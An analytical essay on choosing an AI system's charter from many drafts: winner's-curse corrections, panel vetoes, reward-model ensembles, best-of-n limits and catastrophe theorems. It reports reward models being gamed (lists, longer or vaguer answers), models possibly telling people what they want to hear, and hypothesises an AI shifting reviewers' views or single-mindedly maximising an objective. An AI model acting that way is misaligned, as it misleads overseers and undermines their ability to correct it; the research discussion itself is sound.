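A statistical correction to the winning score is an alternative to a re-test. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) developed estimates and confidence intervals that correct for the luck in such a score. They applied these methods to job-training programmes picked for their estimated effect on earnings, and to neighbourhoods picked for their estimated economic opportunity.

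The correction accounts for the fact that a winning score must be higher than the runner-up's. Suppose 20 people score each charter, so the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the noise is independent between charters. The winner scores 81 and the runner-up 79. The analyst estimates the winner's true approval as 75.4, the value at which a score known to be above 79 would be equally likely to fall above or below 81. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low.

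If the runner-up had scored 71, the estimate would be 80.9, because a charter that wins by ten points would probably have won without luck. Unlike shrinkage, the method doesn't require a prior about how good charters usually are.

Its weakness is that close contests leave a lot of uncertainty. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple form of the test. For each charter, the analyst calculates a p-value, the chance of a score at least as high as the one observed if the charter's true approval were equal to a given bar. The analyst can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the winner is above the bar only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the runner-up's. With a bar of 70, scores of 81 and 79 have p-values of 0.007 and 0.022, so the winner fails. It would pass only with a bar below about 58, which is lower than the pool's average of 60.

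Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid of this conditional limit and a simultaneous one, which allows for the largest error likely among all 100 scores. In the example, the simultaneous limit is about 67. The hybrid uses a small part of its permitted error for a simultaneous limit, so it can't fall far below 67. In exchange, it guarantees accuracy only on average over the charters that might have won. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid is also still somewhat too cautious when the winner is far ahead.

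A fresh panel of 20 would give a lower limit 5.7 points below its own score, however close the first contest was. If it scored the charter at 75, the limit would be about 69. The statistical correction spares the developer a second panel and lets all the ratifiers take part in choosing, but it relies on more assumptions:

- The noise is roughly normal, and the analyst knows its size and how it is correlated between charters.
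- The analyst has the scores of all the charters that competed. If the developer left out the runner-up with 79 points and the next charter had 71, the estimate would rise from 75.4 to 80.9.
- The analyst knows the rule that picked the winner. Several rounds of redrafting in response to critiques are hard to describe in this way.

A fresh panel needs none of this, which is a strong reason to prefer it when people don't fully trust the developer's records. Neither method corrects for appeal, because both estimate how much the wider public would approve of the charter.

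### Panels that differ on purpose

A charter's appeal carries over to a second panel because that panel resembles the first. But some appeal works only on certain people, and a developer can detect it by recruiting panels that differ from each other. In the strictest version, the developer ranks each charter by the lowest score it received from any panel.

Suppose the 200 ratifiers form four panels of 50, each from a different part of the public. One charter contains a passage that adds 30 points to its score in one panel and nothing in the others. The passage raises the charter's average over all 200 people by 7.5 points, which makes it nearly nine times as likely to win a pool of 100. It raises the lowest of the four panel scores by about half a point, if the panels otherwise differ only by noise.

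But the average score can be the better guide. Suppose appeal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points in each panel and is unrelated from one panel to the next. The best of 100 charters by average score then has an expected quality of 10.9, and the best by lowest score about 10. Averaging cancels much of the unrelated appeal, whereas the lowest score comes from a single panel of 50 and is more exposed to chance. Both figures beat the 8.7 expected when everyone finds the same things appealing, so the variety of the panels matters more here than how their scores are combined.

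The least-favourable rule therefore best suits rare passages that strongly affect a minority. It also works better with a few large panels than with many small ones. With 20 panels of ten, the noise in the lowest score has a variance of about 11, compared with 2 for the average of all 200 people.

### Evidence from groups of reward models

Machine-learning researchers have tested the same idea with ensembles, groups of reward models that score each answer together. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. They treated a larger gold model's scores as the truth, as Gao and colleagues had.

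They combined the five scores in three ways. One was the mean, and another was the lowest score. The third subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance of the five scores

They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers and saw no overoptimization when they used the lowest score or the penalty. With the mean, they saw none when the training labels were clean, but some when they had flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In the main test, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with flipped ones.

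This set-up favoured ensembles because the flipped labels were random mistakes, not a preference for flattery or length that all five models could learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from human raters in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

They built two kinds of ensemble. In one, all five models shared their pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, and differed only in the later training on preferences. In the other, each model had its own pretraining run. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

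On a task of summarising Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the same language model without selection, with a larger reward model as judge:

| Who chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

These figures use the mean score. Taking the lowest score did slightly better among the smaller models on this task but was generally worse, which fits the charter calculation above.

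The ensembles failed where their members shared an error. When Eisenstein and colleagues used them to train a language model, about half of its replies in one task were lists, compared with only about 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but in a task that rewarded factual accuracy they became shorter and gave fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All the reward models scored these changes highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble reflects uncertainty about borderline answers, but that all its members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when an answer is unlike anything in their training data.

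Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that share most of one network among several scoring layers, or that average the internal parameters of several reward models into one. It also cites research on the need for diversity among the reward signals.

Two panels drawn at random from the same public are likely to miss the same flaws in a charter, much as models with shared pretraining make the same errors. Panels from different countries, religions or professions are closer to models with separate pretraining, and they should catch more. But some tastes, such as a liking for reassurance, are probably common to nearly everyone. Nor can any panel include people who will be alive in three hundred years. If a charter shifts burdens onto them, every panel may approve it, and even the lowest score will be high. A developer could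 ask one panel to judge on behalf of future people, but its members would have to guess what those people would want.

### What a veto costs

A rule that gives each panel a veto favours charters that no panel objects to. Suppose one charter takes a clear position on harms in the distant future and scores 85 with three panels and 45 with the fourth, while a vague charter scores 62 with all four. The clear charter wins by 75 to 62 if the scores are averaged, but loses by 45 to 62 if only each charter's lowest score counts. Coste and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback for reward models, where relying on the lowest score can reduce performance because it is so cautious.

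Whether the vague charter should win depends on why the fourth panel vetoed the clear one. Its members may have noticed that the clear charter removes a protection they need, and the veto is meant for such cases. Or they may disagree with any definite answer, in which case the AI system will have to settle the question without guidance from the charter.

The penalty for disagreement allows something in between. The clear charter's four scores have a variance of 300, so it still ranks above the vague one if λ is below about 0.043. A developer could also rank charters by their second-lowest score, which lets one panel object without deciding the result. That protects a minority less, so it would be a poor choice if the panels were set up to represent groups whose interests the majority might overlook.

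Giving each panel a veto also makes the fallback more likely to be adopted. If each panel approves the winning charter with probability 0.8 and the panels decide independently, four panels all approve 41 per cent of the time, and ten panels only 11 per cent. Whoever wrote the fallback then has more influence than anyone who scored the drafts. That may be acceptable if the fallback is a sound existing charter. Otherwise it seems better to let the panels influence the choice through an average or a mild penalty, and to hold a single ratifying vote.

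Like critics who report faults, a panel that uses its veto could also be required to name the clause it objects to and say who would be worse off because of it.

### Should ratifiers know how many drafts were discarded?

A fresh panel sees one charter, and its members would judge it differently if they knew it had beaten 99 others. Economists have studied when this knowledge helps. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) models an evaluator who wants to learn a fixed quantity, such as a student's ability, from a result that equals this quantity plus noise. Someone else may have picked the result as the highest of k results, and the evaluator knows k.

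Suppose a proposer's drafts of a charter are all equally good, but ratifiers don't know how good. The drafts differ only in appeal, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A ratifier who reads a random draft and judges its quality by its appeal will be off by about 5 points. The most appealing of 100 drafts averages 12.5 points more appeal than a random draft, and this excess has a standard deviation of only 2.1 points across pools. A ratifier who knows the draft was chosen from 100 can subtract 12.5 points and estimate its quality more accurately than from a random draft. One who assumes there was no selection will overrate the charter by about 12.5 points.

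The advantage depends on the shape of the distribution. The highest of many draws varies less than a single draw when the noise is normal, but more when it is exponential, which has a thicker upper tail. If appeal were exponential with the same standard deviation, the winner's appeal would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 5 for a random draft, so even a ratifier who knew the number of drafts would do worse than with a random draft. The Gumbel distribution falls between these cases. Selecting the highest of k Gumbel draws raises the result by log k times the distribution's scale parameter and leaves its spread unchanged. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that an informed evaluator always gains from selection when −log F is log-concave, where F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, and always loses when −log F is log-convex.

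The correction also requires knowing how much appeal varies. If its standard deviation is 6 points and ratifiers believe it is 5, they will overrate the best of 100 drafts by 2.5 points on average. They would not, on average, overrate a random draft.

In an earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) also consider evaluators who don't know k. This uncertainty tends to harm them. With normally distributed noise and an equal chance that k is 1 or 2, they still often do better than with a random result, but they gain less than if they knew k.

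Selection sometimes does no harm to ratifiers who don't suspect it. Suppose they pass 70 per cent of good charters and 30 per cent of bad ones, and consider both kinds of mistake equally serious. If the developer secretly submits the better of two attempts, the rates become 91 and 51 per cent. Both rise by 21 points, so the extra good charters exactly offset the extra bad ones. Ratifiers with a stricter standard can benefit. If they pass 30 per cent of good charters and 5 per cent of bad ones, a second attempt raises these rates to 51 and about 10 per cent.

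This reassurance does not hold for larger pools. With 100 secret attempts, a bad charter would pass the strict bar more than 99 per cent of the time.

Disclosure can also protect an honest developer. When extra drafts take almost no effort to produce and nobody can check how many there were, sensible ratifiers will assume there were many. They will then discount the statement of a developer who wrote only five drafts as heavily as that of one who wrote a thousand. In the Gumbel case, Di Tillio and colleagues find that the selecting party would be better off if it could commit to not selecting, because the evaluator fully discounts the result and the extra attempts are wasted.

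People may not discount selected evidence as the theory predicts. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on a related model. The participants who selected the evidence behaved much as expected, but the evaluators deviated significantly. Participants who could manipulate the selection always benefited, although in theory this should sometimes have hurt them, probably because the evaluators didn't discount enough. Ratifiers could even take "chosen from 100 drafts" as a recommendation, and in the normal model it is partly one.

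Ratifiers should therefore see the number of drafts along with something to compare the winner against, such as a few random drafts from the pool. These would show them much of how the proposer's drafts usually score. Once ratifiers know that, the number of drafts adds no information in the normal model, because the winner's expected quality is the same fraction of its lead whether it beat nine rivals or 999. The fresh panel could first score the winner and the random drafts without knowing which is which, then learn how many drafts there were and how the first panel scored them before voting.

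## Weighing better drafts against more persuasive ones

Every limit on selection pressure gives up some good drafts to avoid some persuasive bad ones. A small model puts the gain and the loss on the same scale. As before, u is a charter's level in the approval ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For 99 per cent of charters, quality equals u, so approval is a perfect guide. The top 1 per cent are so persuasive that ratifiers prefer them to everything else, but they are harmful, with a quality of −5, where 0 means neither good nor harm.

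### The price of each limit

Best-of-n picks a harmful charter whenever the pool contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it picks the best ordinary charter in the pool. Averaging over both cases gives:

expected quality = n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ − 5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

For a random draw from the top fraction q of a large pool, with q at least 1 per cent, the result is:

expected quality = 1 − q/2 − 0.05995/q

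The average level in the draw is 1 − q/2. Harmful charters make up 0.01/q of the draw. Each has a quality of −5, almost 6 lower than an ordinary charter at the same level, whose quality would be nearly 1.

The next table adds two milder cases. In one, the top 1 per cent of drafts are worthless but harmless, with a quality of 0. In the other, quality equals u throughout, so there is no bad tail.

| Rule | Top 1% harmful | Top 1% worthless | No bad tail |
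|---|---|---|---|
| One random draft | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Best of 3 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Best of 10 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Best of 100 | −2.81 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Draw from the top 35% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Draw from the top 14% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Draw from the top 2% | −2.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

When the top charters are harmful, the best pool has three drafts. With eight or more, the developer would do better to adopt a random draft, and with 18 or more the expected quality is negative. When the top charters are merely worthless, the best pool has 9 or 10 drafts, and the best draw is from the top 14 per cent. If the top charters are neither harmful nor worthless, adding drafts always helps.

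The lottery does better than best-of-n here at almost the same risk. Drawing from the top 35 per cent, the lottery picks a harmful charter 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for best-of-3. But the three charters in best-of-3 are sometimes all poor, whereas the lottery never goes below the top 35 per cent. Well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal by win rate, but win rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are.

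A rule of thumb shows where these settings come from. Let b be the share of bad charters at the top of the ranking and H the harm each one does. One more draft raises the average level of the winner by about 1/(n + 1)². It also raises the chance of a bad winner by about b, at a cost of 1 + H. The two balance when:

n ≈ 1/√(b(1 + H)) − 1

Applying the same reasoning to the lottery gives q ≈ √(2b(1 + H)). With b = 0.01 and H = 5, the number of drafts comes to 3.1 and q to 35 per cent. Only the product of b and 1 + H matters, so the limit is the same for a flaw that is ten times rarer and about ten times more harmful.

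A developer who compares three drafts instead of 100 gives up 0.24 if there is no harmful tail, but one who compares 100 loses 3.4 if there is. If these are the only two possibilities, the smaller pool is better unless the developer is at least 93 per cent sure that there is no harmful tail.

Real data can have the same shape. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs until one passed a set of simple tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and a faulty program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points. If no program passed, the score was 0. When faulty programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for weak models it could be zero, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a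 program that passes is more likely to be faulty.

### What a developer could know beforehand

The developer sets n and q, so it can calculate the multiplier exactly. The model also depends on how common the harmful charters are, where they rank and how much harm they do, none of which the developer can learn from approval scores.

As in the reassurance example, a small pilot could easily mislead. A random sample of twenty charters has an 82 per cent chance of containing no harmful one, and a careful panel would then find that approval predicts quality perfectly, even though the correlation across all charters is only 0.30. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule for how small a fraction to keep, no selection would be allowed at a correlation of 0.30, but any amount would be allowed at 1. They calculate that safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, and no panel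 could measure it that precisely.

Knowing how heavy the error's tail is would not be enough to predict how selection affects quality either. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi where high errors go with low quality, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

The choice depends on differences among the leading candidates, so an overall correlation between scores and quality is the wrong thing to measure. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score chooses at random and gets an average quality of 0.74, even if its scores track quality well across a large set of questions.

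This is another reason to send the slow panel mostly high-scoring charters. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that as the pool grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers in the highest score band. In the worked model, about half of the top 20 charters out of 1,000 are harmful, so a panel that read those 20 would learn how common harmful charters are and where they fall in the ranking.

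Iyengar also shows that a pilot can work well when answers are checkable. His method, SPLIT, uses a small set of labelled examples to decide how many answers to generate, which models to use, and how much checking to do. On new problems it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The pilot only needs to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change the result. That helps with charters, where a panel may be too generous to every draft. But SPLIT learns from many problems of the same kind, and a developer may choose a charter only once.

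The harm from a bad charter is the hardest quantity to estimate. A panel can recognise that a charter neglects a vulnerable group, but the damage depends on how many people the AI affects and for how long. The best settings depend on the square root of the harm, so an error in the estimate changes them less than proportionally. If the true harm is four times the developer's estimate, the right fraction for the lottery roughly doubles, from 35 to 69 per cent.

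Harm also needs a reference point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two. The first, the baseline, is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the AI. The second, much lower, is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, as if everything people had done to improve it were undone. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the second point. If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome is only slightly below the baseline. For charters, the natural baseline is the fallback. If the fallback has a quality of 0.7, none of the rules in the first column of the table is worth using.

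### Does searching a large space end in catastrophe?

Aouad and colleagues cite *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) as showing that an agent pursuing an objective over a large space of outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability. The paper's theorems are about how much information a safe objective must contain, which is a slightly different claim.

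They consider a very capable AI that understands its environment and does whatever best achieves an objective fixed in advance. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning that it scores only outcomes, and it matches people's true values imperfectly. Under their conditions, acting at random is much safer than pursuing a random goal. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

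For expected performance to stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this much information about people's values:

information ≥ D/p

Here p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, calculated for the outcome with the highest average. D is a KL divergence that grows as the value of pursuing an unrelated goal approaches zero. If the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated goal is worth about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. The objective needs D divided by p bits, which is a very large number because any particular good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective has to be right about many alternatives. If p is one in a million, the objective needs 2.3 million bits, while choosing one charter out of 100 conveys at most 6.6 bits.

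The theorem limits expected performance but does not give a probability of catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that catastrophe is possible in a similar setting, and explains that calculating its probability would require assigning a probability to each imperfect objective. Treating simpler objectives as more likely, which is the obvious method, can give almost any answer, depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

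The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good tells us nothing about the others. This is plainly false for charters and most other things people care about. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and every outcome in a group is equally good. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

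That argument seems weak for broad groups. "Nobody loses a basic protection" covers a vast range of outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach one of them in nearly any environment. If p is close to 1, the bound falls to a few bits. But people may be unable to define such a group precisely enough for a very capable AI, and the theorem assumes that the groups are known. So the result is a serious warning about narrow objectives, but it doesn't show how much trouble a sensible general objective would cause.

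An AI that interprets a charter also contributes information about human values, learned from a great deal of human writing. In the theorem, all information about human values in the objective counts, whatever its source, so the charter and its interpreter together contain far more than 6.6 bits.

The theorem is about what an AI does with its objective after people adopt it, while n and q describe how people choose the text. If an AI single-mindedly maximised a charter, the danger would remain even if the charter had been the only draft. A charter can reduce this danger by including rules about actions themselves, such as a ban on deception whatever its results. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether today's systems, which do not explicitly maximise anything once training ends, are safe.

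A result called Goldilocks' Law supports a middle course. However little information the designer can convey, some combination of objective and level of optimisation does better than acting without knowledge. This resembles the peak at three drafts. But the law guarantees only that a good level exists, and a developer still has to find it.

### The case for a wider search

The worked model assumes that the 1 per cent of charters ratifiers rank highest are harmful, with a quality of −5. Ratifiers might instead rank them highest because they are exceptionally good. If their quality is +5, best-of-3 has an expected quality of 0.87 and best-of-100 has 3.53, so capping the pool at three loses most of the available benefit. The two cases look identical until someone examines the charters. A developer choosing between these pool sizes on average quality alone should prefer 100 drafts if the chance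 that the top 1 per cent is harmful is below 44 per cent.

A language model often needs many attempts to produce a good answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems, many of which the model could solve only occasionally. Iyengar uses the same data to show that one small Llama model eventually produced a correct answer to 98 per cent of the harder problems, but a majority vote picked the correct answer only about 43 per cent of the time. A tight cap on attempts would have excluded many of those correct answers, but a larger pool would have been little use without a better way to recognise them.

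Judging drafts more accurately can help more than choosing from fewer of them. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of a checker's mistakes on 512 school mathematics questions, each with 32 answers from a small model. A perfect checker chose a correct answer 77 per cent of the time. Reversing 10 per cent of its verdicts lowered this to 53 per cent, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it to 29 per cent. Choosing at random would have given 21 per cent, and a checker that looked only at the format of the answers did no better.

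In the worked model, suppose the slow panel reads the winner before adoption and catches nine in ten harmful charters, and that a fallback with a quality of 0 takes effect when it does. The best pool size rises from three drafts to seven, and expected quality rises from 0.57, the most a cap alone can achieve, to 0.77. If the panel also wrongly rejects one in ten good charters, expected quality is still 0.69. A cap is still needed, because with 100 drafts expected quality would be only 0.04 even without wrongful rejections.

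Better judgement helps in the normal model too. If ratifiers had more time, or heard a strong case against each charter as in the debate experiments, the standard deviation of appeal might fall from 5 points to 2.5. The expected quality of the best of 100 drafts would then rise from 8.7 points to 10.9. That 2.2-point gain is almost as large as the gain from producing ten times as many drafts.

Adding judges can lower the quality of accepted charters. Suppose good and bad charters are equally common, and each good one convinces 90 per cent of readers while each bad one convinces 60 per cent. If one reader decides, 60 per cent of the accepted charters are good. If the majority of a very large panel decides, every charter passes and only 50 per cent are good. Iyengar proves that quality falls when extra votes raise the acceptance rate of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good answers.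 Language-model judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

### When is persuasion legitimate?

A charter can win approval by giving ratifiers a good reason they had not considered. This kind of persuasion isn't appeal in the sense used here, because the reason is part of what makes the charter good. A developer who treated every change of mind as a warning sign would favour charters that repeat what people already think.

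Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a way to separate good influence from bad without first deciding which opinions are right. Their standard is the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then state their opinions on the same questions again. If talking to an AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as this process does, that is some evidence that the AI's influence is legitimate.

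An experiment used 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls in the United States, covering topics such as taxation, energy and how chatbots should behave. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six leading AI models of 2025. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On average, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, while the control group showed no such pattern.

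In the earlier polls on US politics, opinions had become less spread out and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed. After conversations with the models, the partisan gap did not shrink and opinions were slightly more spread out, though this increase was not clearly different from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

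The results are reassuring about ordinary conversation but are weak evidence about selected text. The instructions presented the model to participants as a discussion partner, and nobody picked its replies for their persuasive effect. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, also acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They consider little or no agreement with the polls concerning, but advise developers not to train models to maximise agreement. Choosing charters for their agreement with past polls would have the same problem as choosing them for approval.

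Participants rated some models as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, but the models changed participants' opinions by similar amounts. So asking ratifiers whether a charter felt manipulative would probably reveal little about how much it had influenced them.

A developer could hold a deliberative poll on a few finalists. Ratifiers would score the charters, hear the best case for and against each one, and score them again. A large fall in approval would suggest that the first score depended on surface appeal. This comes closer than a quick vote to showing what ratifiers would think after a year with able critics. It is still imperfect, because somebody has to write the briefing material.

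### If people can change the charter later

So far, adoption in the model has been permanent. Suppose instead that a harmful charter would do its −5 of harm evenly over ten years, but people notice the problem and replace it after one. The harm is then −0.5, and if the replacement has a quality of 0, the best pool again has seven drafts instead of three. Replacing a harmful charter after one year is therefore worth as much as having a panel that catches nine harmful charters in ten.

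Being able to reverse a choice matters even more when the best charters might be exceptionally good, because people can keep a success and drop a failure. Suppose the top 1 per cent of charters are equally likely to have a quality of +5 or −5. If adoption is final, best-of-3 has an expected quality of 0.72 and best-of-100 only 0.36. If people can reverse a harmful choice after a tenth of its term, best-of-3 rises to 0.79 and best-of-100 to 1.79, which makes best-of-100 much better.

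All this depends on people noticing the harm. If they notice only half of the harmful charters, the best pool shrinks to four drafts. The harmful charters were also the most persuasive in the pool, so their faults may be the hardest to see. Harm to people in the distant future gives no early signal like the one OpenAI's users provided, and it may be too late to undo when it appears.

An AI acting on a charter could also change the opinions of the people who review it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its user likes, and find that optimising the measured preference can then harm the true goal. An AI whose charter gives little weight to future people might, without any hidden aim, discuss them in ways that make its users care less about them. Reviewers could guard against this by writing down in advance what would count as failure and including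 people who rarely use the system.

Marklund and colleagues also expect that updating an AI's objective during use would be safer than setting it once. People could correct the AI as they watched it act, and the AI could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. They have not proved that updating prevents catastrophe, and they leave the question of when it does to future work.

A limited trial makes it easier to reverse the adoption of a charter. The developer could first use the charter in a few low-stakes applications, set an expiry date, and keep the previous charter ready to restore. If the trial goes badly, the developer should not just adopt the charter with the next-highest approval, since that would continue the same search for approval. What people learned from the trial should count for more than the original scores. Where an AI's mistakes could not be undone, a successful trial in low-stakes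 uses is weak evidence, and the tighter limits still apply.
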